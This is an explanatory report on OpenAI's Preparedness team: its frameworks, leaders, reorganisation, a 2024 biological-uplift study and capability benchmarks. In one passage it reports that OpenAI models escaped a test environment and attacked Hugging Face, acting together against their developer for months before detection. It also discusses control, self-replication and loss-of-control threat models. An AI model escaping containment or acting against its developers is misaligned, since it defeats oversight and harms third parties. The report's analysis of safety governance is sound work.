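# OpenAI's Preparedness team: its founding, leadership, published evaluations and critics

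## What the Preparedness team was set up to do

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit in the UK. The team's job was to find out whether the company's most advanced models could help cause catastrophes, and to plan for that before release. Two months later OpenAI published the team's rules, the Preparedness Framework, and in April 2025 it replaced them with a second version. Much of the argument about the team stems from these two documents, because they set out what OpenAI promised to test, which results would hold a model back, and who could make that decision.

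### The founding announcement

Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist on leave from MIT, was the team's first head. At MIT he directed the Center for Deployable Machine Learning, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI creates new team to assess AI risks* (2023). OpenAI introduced the team in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, a post that listed three questions. How dangerous are the most capable models when people misuse them, now and in the future? How can a developer build a sound system for monitoring, evaluating, predicting and protecting against dangerous capabilities? What could someone do with a model's stolen weights, the learned numbers that in effect are the model?

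The announcement also named the risks the team would cover: persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; and "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model that copies itself and keeps itself running without human help. To find dangers nobody had listed, OpenAI ran a public contest with $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. Hundreds of people entered, with ideas ranging from setting off a financial crisis to tampering with a patient's medicine doses. Roughly 70% of entrants stressed that the models could make malicious actors more persuasive.

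In a talk on 9 December 2023, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry explained why OpenAI needed another safety team. He said the Safety Systems team worked on stopping people from abusing OpenAI's products, while the Superalignment team worried about AI systems that themselves turn on people. The Preparedness team would focus on "bad people doing bad things with AI", and in particular on how their options would change as models improved. He wanted the team to measure the current level of risk, forecast how it would change, and work out the procedures and partnerships needed to contain it.

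Madry repeatedly stressed the need for evidence. In his written testimony to a US Senate forum that same week, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), he said he wanted to move the discussion of catastrophic risk from hypothetical scenarios to measurements and data-driven predictions. In the talk he added that anyone who says a risk is *not* real yet should have a very good basis for saying so. He also admitted that the field did not have much science so far. "We really need to have science," he repeated in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), on the day the framework came out.

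### How the 2023 framework worked

That day was 18 December 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death to many people. It had four risk categories, close to those in the announcement, and four levels for each: low, medium, high and critical. Low meant roughly no significant problem yet. The higher levels, in condensed form, were these:

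| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time key tasks take | Develops high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a detailed attack plan alone | Does this across all software, or invents and executes new attacks from a general goal |
| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | Lets people with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a new one | Lets anyone create a known threat, lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without humans |
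| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Convinces almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, such as a rented server | Does open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step toward self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the wild, steals itself past current security, or does AI research with full autonomy |

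OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

Each model was to get two scores in each category. The pre-mitigation score described the model at its most dangerous, without safeguards. The post-mitigation score came from running the same tests with safeguards on. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below. If the pre-mitigation score was high in any category, OpenAI also had to tighten security to prevent anyone from stealing the model and removing its safeguards.

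The Preparedness team kept the Scorecard, the running record of risk scores, and designed and ran the evaluations behind it. It also had to forecast how the risks would change, check that the level definitions still made sense, and watch for "unknown unknowns", arguing for a new risk category if it found one. Every month it sent a report to the Safety Advisory Group (a panel of staff from across the company), OpenAI's leadership and the board of directors. If a danger developed suddenly, the team could ask the advisory group for an urgent review.

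OpenAI included a worked example in the document. In it, the team finds that a newly trained model scores high on persuasion before safeguards, and puts the evidence in its monthly report. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, which stops the release until safeguards bring the score down to medium and triggers extra security, probably against foreign disinformation groups. The team consults colleagues and proposes safeguards. The advisory group agrees, and the chair sends the plan to the leadership, with copies of everything to the board. The leadership approves the plan, and the board does not overrule it. The team then keeps testing the model with and without safeguards, an outside audit confirms the medium score, and the release goes ahead.

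Everyone in this story agrees, so it shows little about what would happen in a dispute. The governance rules gave the final decision on each case to the "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the CEO or someone the CEO designates. These decisions included changes to the Scorecard, so the leadership could settle the score itself as well as the response to it. Only the board could reverse its decisions. The leadership appointed the members and chair of the advisory group, in consultation with the board, but could also act without the group, which, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

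The team could therefore recommend but not block. It would send its findings directly to the board every month. An audience member at Madry's talk worried that an advisory group made up only of OpenAI employees had an obvious selection bias. Madry replied that the group existed to guide internal governance, that it would also receive outside input, and that he disliked groupthink.

### The testing promises

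Four commitments in the 2023 text matter for the later dispute over whether OpenAI kept its word.

- **Frequency.** OpenAI would run its evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, before, during and after training. This included every rise of more than twofold in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It also included any major algorithmic breakthrough.
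- **Fine-tuned versions.** It would test base models and also versions given further training for the particular kind of misuse in question, with no safeguards in place.
- **Outside audits.** Qualified, independent third parties would audit the Scorecard evaluations and the safeguards, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. The advisory group would set the timetable, and the leadership or the board could also ask for an audit.
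- **Safety drills.** The advisory group would call for emergency exercises, with once a year as the recommended minimum.

Some commitments are worded more firmly than others. The twofold trigger is a number that an outsider could in principle check. The audit promise has no date, and in the worked example OpenAI added the proviso "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

Early reviewers liked the framework's design more than its thresholds. In *OpenAI preparedness framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, welcomed the basic idea of testing for dangerous capabilities and committing publicly, in advance, to decisions based on the results. He hoped the finished version would have lower thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the document had exceeded his expectations.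 But he found it vague in places and thought the critical thresholds were too high, given that a mistake there could mean losing everything. He added that the framework relied on OpenAI honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics.

### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described it as focusing more sharply on the risks that matter most and setting stronger requirements for safeguards. OpenAI argued that its models had until then been too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards, but that this would soon change. It was also releasing models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep pace, with slower expert studies to check them.

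OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced four levels with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical when it opens an unprecedented kind of route. Severe harm now meant that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage runs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development as well. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would suffice at Critical, so it promised to halt development at that threshold until it had. It also expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*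 announced the company's first Critical rating.

OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because, it said, they had played no operational part in its work. This changed little about what it could release, since medium models could already be released, but the public lost a way to track how close a model was to the dangerous levels. OpenAI also dropped the post-mitigation score, which came from rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model, an approach it called flawed. It replaced the score with a written report on each safeguard and how well it works. That seems right, because a model that refuses a plain request in a test may still comply once a determined user finds a way around the refusal.

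Persuasion was the most visible category to be dropped, leaving OpenAI tracking only biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. To qualify, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed answers from society at large. It would deal with them through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported in their headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

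OpenAI's reasoning is weakest where it relies on whether a harm can be remedied. That test works for ordinary propaganda, which others can expose and answer. It works much less well for the 2023 version's critical level, a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, because the model might already have convinced the people who would have to remedy the harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation as a risk again. But OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand.

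Under a new clause, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back that up. OpenAI reasons that a reckless release elsewhere raises the danger for everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. The public announcement is a real constraint and probably the best part of the clause, but OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold.

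OpenAI loosened its testing promises. It no longer commits to testing at each twofold increase in compute. It now tests before release, and tests a checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. It brings in outside evaluators if it decides a release warrants it, "when available and feasible". It also gave safety drills lower priority than continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.

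The 2025 text calls for testing a model version that hardly ever refuses, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to publish the weights. The principle is that a test should match the access an attacker would have, which is reasonable for a model that people reach only through OpenAI's servers. But it fits poorly with the founding question about stolen weights, since a thief could fine-tune the model at will. The change log describes this part of the revision as providing "more detail".

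In 2023 OpenAI made the Preparedness team one of the framework's five elements and spelled out the team's duties. The 2025 version never uses the team's name and refers only to "our team". The Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework together with the head of the safety organization, and a report on each covered model replaces the monthly report to the board. By then OpenAI had moved Madry to other work. These changes don't prove that the team had stopped working, and the 2026 governance document still mentions a Head of Preparedness, but outside readers could no longer learn the team's responsibilities from the framework.

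### The critics of the second version

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called the new version a definite improvement, with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. He especially welcomed its attention to misalignment when OpenAI uses a model internally, meaning the danger that the model pursues aims its makers did not intend. But he also called the new version "underspecified and totally inadequate". Though OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the text generally doesn't say how much assurance is sufficient, so he wrote that it "isn't much of a commitment".

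Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted each provision of the framework by how strongly it pushes someone to act, from "allows" through "encourages" and "requests" to "demands". They also compared the framework's coverage with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk. They found that the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of these risks and demands evaluation of none. It encourages the release of models with medium capabilities and allows the CEO to release more dangerous ones.

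These findings are not equally strong. Coggins and colleagues define a demand as something nobody can work around, and hardly any voluntary company policy could meet that standard. The finding about medium models describes a permission that dates from 2023. The paper also lists the CEO, Sam Altman, as a co-leader of the board's Safety and Security Committee, based on a May 2024 announcement, but he left the committee that September.

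The point about the CEO's power is much harder to answer because it rests on OpenAI's own words. The leadership appoints the advisory group, provides the resources for the work, and may reject the group's advice or decide without it. Coggins and colleagues placed only one provision at the strongest end of their scale, the "filibuster" line, which stops the advisory group from blocking the leadership. The board can still reverse a decision, but Coggins and colleagues note that its public attempt to hold the CEO to account in 2023 failed.

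In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes the purpose of this work as identifying progress in capability and then planning its response. Madry saw his team's role as supplying the facts and science. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement depends on OpenAI honoring its spirit. Coggins and colleagues don't consider it a reliable safety policy, because OpenAI's leadership is allowed to ignore the advice it gets.

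## Who has led the team, and whether it still exists

Madry ran the Preparedness team for about nine months. In July 2024, Sam Altman wrote on X that Madry had a new and very important research project, and that two other OpenAI executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, were taking over the team "as part of unifying our safety work". A spokesperson added that Madry would have a bigger role in the research organization, Kaur and Biswas reported for Reuters. According to The Information, which broke the story, researcher Tejal Patwardhan would manage much of the team's work.

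OpenAI made this sound like a promotion, but one former senior employee, speaking anonymously, found it alarming and told the newsletter Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person at OpenAI "with a safety-focused role who was empowered at all". Even under Madry, the team could only make recommendations, so "empowered" presumably meant that the leadership listened to him.

### From Madry to Scandinaro

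Neither successor stayed long. Weng left OpenAI in November 2024 and went to Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by former OpenAI staff. Johannes Heidecke took over Weng's other job as head of Safety Systems, the larger organization that houses the Preparedness team. On 14 April 2025, the day before OpenAI published its second framework, Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" three weeks earlier. He had joined a team working on healthcare applications after eleven years without writing code.

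OpenAI had not announced this. When Obsolete asked, a spokesperson said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework and was now focusing on other things. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread the preparedness work across several teams dealing with capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had led the group for about two months, and the chair would rotate, with one-year terms.

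That last remark got too little attention at the time, since the argument of August 2026 is about much the same thing. OpenAI had already distributed the team's work once, sixteen months earlier, and said so openly.

Who ran that work between Candela's move and February 2026 is not public. Agarwal chaired the group that reviews the evidence and, according to the spokesperson, decided which safeguards the test results called for, but that is a different job from leading the people who produce the evidence. Heidecke is a more likely candidate, since *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that his work as head of Safety Systems included the preparedness evaluations. Patwardhan may also have continued to manage the work day to day, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have given anyone the title. At the end of 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with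 a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) mistakenly named Madry as the previous head and left out Candela and Weng.

Altman advertised the vacancy himself on 27 December 2025. He warned applicants that the job would be stressful and said models were improving quickly and "starting to present some real challenges". He wanted someone who could help defenders use the models' cybersecurity capabilities while keeping those capabilities from attackers, do something similar for biology, and gain confidence in the safety of systems that can improve themselves.

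The job listing, OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, offered $555,000 a year plus equity. The new head would lead a small team and own the preparedness strategy "end-to-end". After nine months of distributed work, OpenAI wanted one "directly responsible leader" to build and coordinate the evaluations, threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to serious harm) and safeguards, and to ensure that test results informed launch decisions.

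Dylan Scandinaro announced on 3 February 2026 that he was taking the job. He had been a member of the technical staff at Anthropic since May 2025 and, before that, a product manager at Google DeepMind, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026). Altman called him "by far the best candidate". Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and added that there was not much time, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

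OpenAI's May 2026 governance document lists the holder of the post among the officers who may propose changes to the document, separately from the Head of Safety Systems.

### The July 2026 reorganization

Two months later Heidecke told staff he was leaving. Zeff, who broke the story in Wired on 10 July, had seen a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explaining the new structure. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, would be interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. Stan counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead.

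One reason Chen gave was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. As a result, he wrote, it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a public statement, he said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Agarwal also left in July. So did Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist. Achiam had held that title only since early 2026, when OpenAI broke up the mission alignment team he led and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Scandinaro was still in place, and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that the company still had a Head of Preparedness.

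### The dispute over disbanding

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work by subject, with different people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. Scandinaro had stayed at the company and moved to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed these details and added that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

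On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

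In both accounts, the work continues and is divided by subject under different people. The accounts differ on whether those people still make up a team. OpenAI's three areas are the three categories in its 2025 framework.

OpenAI's job pages offer some support for the denial. *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, in a copy from 10 August 2026, still refers to "the Preparedness team" in the present tense. *Data Scientist, Preparedness* places the team within Safety Systems, and OpenAI also advertised for people to join Preparedness and work on recursive self-improvement, the subject Scandinaro moved to. But the pages are weak evidence about what happened at the end of July, because they are themselves undated and companies often leave old wording on their job pages.

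OpenAI's job listing *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* is more informative. The person hired would work closely with "Bio and Cyber Leads" while developing threat models for every area of misuse and for loss of control. A team can evidently have both subject leads and someone who looks across all the subjects. If OpenAI has filled that post and kept it, critics have less reason to worry that no one is looking at the whole picture, but there is no public information on whether it has.

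The spokesperson's statement includes three subject leads and a head of safety, but no Head of Preparedness. Scandinaro may well be the lead for self-improvement, which would make the former head one of three equals, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. It also does not seem to have said since August who holds the old title, or whether anyone does. Jain was "interim" in July and simply "head of safety" in August.

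The Financial Times was probably right about what changed, and OpenAI may be right that a group called Preparedness still exists. The name matters less than the job OpenAI advertised in December 2025, which made one person directly responsible for evaluations, threat models and safeguards across all the risks. According to OpenAI's description of the new structure, the lowest-ranking person responsible for all of that is Jain, who also runs the rest of safety.

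### One team or several leads

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the restructuring by saying that the company's technical advances called for "more robust" safeguards. He said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as quoted in Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. A serious argument for this is that a central team often sees a model late, when its design is fixed and a launch date is near, and that the people writing the assessments are not the ones who know the model best. A central office can also become, as The Next Web put it, "the place where warnings go to be filed". A cybersecurity lead who works with the engineers throughout training can notice a new ability early and start on the safeguards at once, which is more valuable when release cycles are shorter.

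Dividing the work by subject also has an advantage over OpenAI's 2025 division by function, in which one group measured capabilities and another built safeguards. Under that arrangement, there might be no one responsible for a particular risk from beginning to end. A biological lead is responsible for all the work on biological risk, so OpenAI can hold that person to account if the safeguards are too weak.

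The critics' first point is that some risks don't belong to any one subject. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the incident involved both hacking skill and models acting together against their developer's wishes, so it isn't obvious which subject lead should have foreseen it. The original team also had to look for unlisted risks, which someone responsible for a single risk has little reason to do.

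The incident is awkward for both sides, however. The Next Web presents it as the kind of event the team existed to anticipate, and reports that the escape went on for months before anyone caught it. OpenAI still had its single team during those months, and a Head of Preparedness for at least part of them, so a central team evidently didn't guarantee the full view that its defenders now miss. Containing models during tests may never have been this team's responsibility, but then any judgment of the team depends heavily on how OpenAI defines its responsibilities.

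Their second point is about distance from product pressure, which depends on the reporting lines. The Next Web describes the subject leads as sitting inside the teams that ship the product, while OpenAI says they report to Jain. If OpenAI is right, a lead's immediate boss still works only on safety. The next boss up, Glaese, is a vice president who runs both research and safety, so disagreements between the two now go to Glaese. That could help, since Glaese has the authority to slow research down in response to a warning. It could equally mean that conflicts get settled before anyone at the top hears of them.

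OpenAI is under strong commercial pressure. It is preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at around $1 trillion, according to Calcalist. The Next Web reports that Altman has told staff to cut "side quests" and that the company calls the restructuring "streamlining". An unnamed source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that staff were not focused enough. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke up the team to ship faster, and another anonymous source told Axios that the wider run of departures was a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

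Critics also see a pattern in OpenAI's disbanding of its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI readiness team that October and its mission alignment team in early 2026. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment until he quit, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favor of "shiny products", repeating a charge he had made when he left. The pattern is real, but the teams did different work. The mission alignment team existed to promote the company's mission, and closing it didn't remove any tests for dangerous capabilities. Superalignment seems the more relevant precedent, because a team with its own name and leaders can still go without resources. According to Fortune, as cited by Obsolete, OpenAI never gave Superalignment the computing power it had promised.

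The Next Web proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI would announce its next pause itself or leave somebody else to discover it. So far OpenAI has done reasonably well. On the day of its denial it disclosed a two-week halt in training after the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and on 1 September it announced the Critical rating for Astra. Someone inside the company, whom OpenAI has not identified, was still able to reach an expensive conclusion and have the leadership accept it.

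That anonymity is the best reason to want a named head. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had done it, or who was working on it. This was hard even for an insider, and even though one team was at least nominally responsible for the work for much of that time. Brockman argues for placing safety staff close to the models, but that is no reason to do without one person who answers for all of them. OpenAI could have both, and its December 2025 listing described more or less that, with a small core team and partners throughout the company. Chen's complaint about coordination, if anything, supports having a coordinator.

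Distance from product pressure is harder to get inside any company, however it is organized. In November 2026 OpenAI began to let in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study or test AI models, are to evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring from within. The protocols cover disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. This addresses independence more directly than moving a team from one vice president to another, but it is a pilot, and outside assessors can't do the daily work of preparing for a release.

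### Christiano joins the board's safety committee

The remaining check is the board, through its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its original members included Madry and Weng, who were running preparedness work. By April 2025 both had left the roles that had put them on the committee. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, has chaired it since September 2024.

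Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI years earlier, announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining the nonprofit's board and this committee. The announcement came three weeks after the argument over the Preparedness team. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular", and that the world should judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

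He thinks AI systems may soon be able to do AI research on their own, which could speed up progress so much that people permanently lose control of the result. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he was encouraged that the other committee members, the board and the leadership took the problem seriously.

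Christiano brings technical knowledge to a committee that has to judge evidence prepared by the people it oversees. He can't replace a head of preparedness, since board members don't run tests. But under the May 2026 governance document, OpenAI must present material changes to that document to this committee and publish its reasons. If OpenAI formally removes the Head of Preparedness from the list of officers and treats the change as material, it will have to explain the change to the committee, including Christiano.

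## The evaluations and benchmarks the team published

The board committee that Christiano joined has to rely on the findings of OpenAI's capability evaluations, most of which run inside the company. Between January 2024 and April 2025, members of the Preparedness team published five pieces of work that outsiders can examine. One was a trial with human volunteers on biological threats. The other four were benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) for software engineering and AI research. Tejal Patwardhan is an author of all five, and Madry of the first three.

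### The 2024 biological-threat study

The trial tested whether GPT-4 made it easier to plan a biological attack than the internet already did. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the method and includes an invitation to apply for jobs on the Preparedness team.

The team recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people chosen at random could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat. Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. An outside expert scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert checked the scores.

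The experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than those without it, and the students scored 0.25 points higher. On completeness, the experts gained 0.82 points and the students 0.41. Access to the model didn't save time or make the tasks feel easier. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift", where uplift means how much better people do with a model than without it.

None of these differences was statistically significant, meaning chance could too easily have produced them. OpenAI compared the groups on every measure and every task, and with so many comparisons a few will look significant by chance. It therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable rate of false alarms by the number of comparisons. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction.

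With 25 people on each side, the study could detect only very large effects. By a standard calculation, a single comparison, uncorrected for multiple testing, has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. If the correction covered all fifty combinations of five measures, five tasks and two groups, the gain would have to be nearly 1.2 standard deviations, enough to lift an average participant into roughly the top eighth of the unaided group. The null result is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4 did not transform people's ability to plan an attack, but it doesn't rule out a moderate improvement, and the averages did go up.

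This is awkward for a study that OpenAI meant as a "tripwire". OpenAI pointed out that missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, whereas the usual statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms. It also admitted that nobody knew how much uplift should count as worrying.

The 2023 framework's "high" risk level was about people with basic training, but the study never gave such people a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. For security reasons, only the experts received that research version. The students had the ordinary version, and some spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals, so their small gain partly reflects GPT-4's safeguards. OpenAI also switched off the model's browsing and data-analysis tools, and tested planning on paper rather than laboratory work.

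These results should not reassure anyone about later models. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of Safety Systems, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level in biology. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI soon gave that classification to ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user.

### Four benchmarks of software and research ability

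The tasks in the other four publications do not look dangerous. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI presents a cleaned-up set of software bugs and thanks the Preparedness team for its support. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests models on machine-learning competitions, *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) on paid freelance work, and *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) on reproducing published research.

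| Benchmark | A typical task | Size | Grading | Best headline score at launch | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project | 500 tasks | Hidden software tests | GPT-4o: 33.2% | None, only estimates of how long a developer would need |
| MLE-bench | Train a model for a past competition on the website Kaggle | 75 competitions | Comparison with the final leaderboard | o1-preview: a medal in 16.9% | The original contestants |
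| SWE-Lancer | Do a job from the freelance site Upwork, or choose the best proposal for one | Over 1,400 tasks | Software tests, or the original manager's choice | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 26.2% of engineering and 44.9% of management tasks | The original managers, for the second kind of task |
| PaperBench | Rebuild the experiments of a machine-learning paper from scratch | 20 papers, 8,316 requirements | An AI judge with a weighted rubric | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 21.0% | On three papers, people with PhD-level training scored 41.4% and o1 26.6% |

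In SWE-bench Verified, a model is given a project's code and a description of a problem, and must change the code to fix it. Hidden tests check that the change solves the problem and doesn't break anything else. Academic researchers had built the original SWE-bench, but many of its tasks were vague or had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 tasks and threw out 68.3% of them. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of that rise came from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had understated models' abilities.

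MLE-bench gives an agent (a model that can use tools and work through many steps) a competition's description and data, a graphics processor and 24 hours. The agent has to train a separate model and submit that model's predictions. It earns a medal if it would have placed high enough among the human entrants, which in the largest competitions means the top 10%. A perfect score would take 75 medals, and Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had ever won medals in that many competitions.

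SWE-Lancer scores models by the dollar value of the jobs they complete, which range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned $208,050 out of a possible $500,800 on the public part of the dataset, according to Analytics Vidhya's *OpenAI’s SWE-Lancer Benchmark* (2025). The Decoder reported that it earned over $400,000 on the full million-dollar set.

PaperBench needs a more elaborate scoring method because a replication can't simply be marked right or wrong. The team worked with one of each paper's original authors to break the replication down into a tree of requirements. Each branch ends in small pass-or-fail items, which check whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. Each item is weighted by importance. A branch's score is the weighted average of the items below it, and this calculation is repeated up to the top of the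 tree.

In an invented example, a paper has a main experiment (weight 3) and a side experiment (weight 1). For each experiment, the rubric has items for writing the code (weight 1), running it (weight 1) and matching the results (weight 2). An agent writes and runs the code for the main experiment but gets different results, so it scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 50%. For the side experiment it only writes the code, which earns 1 / 4 = 25%. Its overall score is (3 × 50% + 1 × 25%) / 4, or about 44%, although it has not reproduced any findings. Claude's 21.0% therefore doesn't mean that it replicated a fifth of the papers.

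Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt to replicate a paper, so Starace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini instead, for about $66 per attempt. They compared its grades with human grades on five partial replications. It scored 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing gets 0.49. That seems adequate for comparing models, though they concede that o3-mini is less accurate than an expert.

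The human comparison is also weaker than it looks. Eight people took part, and the 41.4% comes from the best of three attempts at each of three papers after 48 hours of work. Participants could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants, so the result doesn't compare AI with people working unaided. In a longer run, o1 led early but hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

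All these scores depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. On MLE-bench, o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. On PaperBench, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% when Starace and colleagues stopped it from quitting early and changed its prompts. The same changes lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 16.1%, which reversed the two models' ranking. Starace and colleagues said they did not regard their results as the models' upper limit.

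### Bug fixes as a warning sign

The team measured such things because the framework's model autonomy category included AI that could improve itself. AI research involves a lot of coding, preparing data and running experiments. Chan and colleagues warned that if a model could do all this alone, new capabilities might arrive faster than people could learn to secure and control them. Rising scores were supposed to be a sign that this was getting closer.

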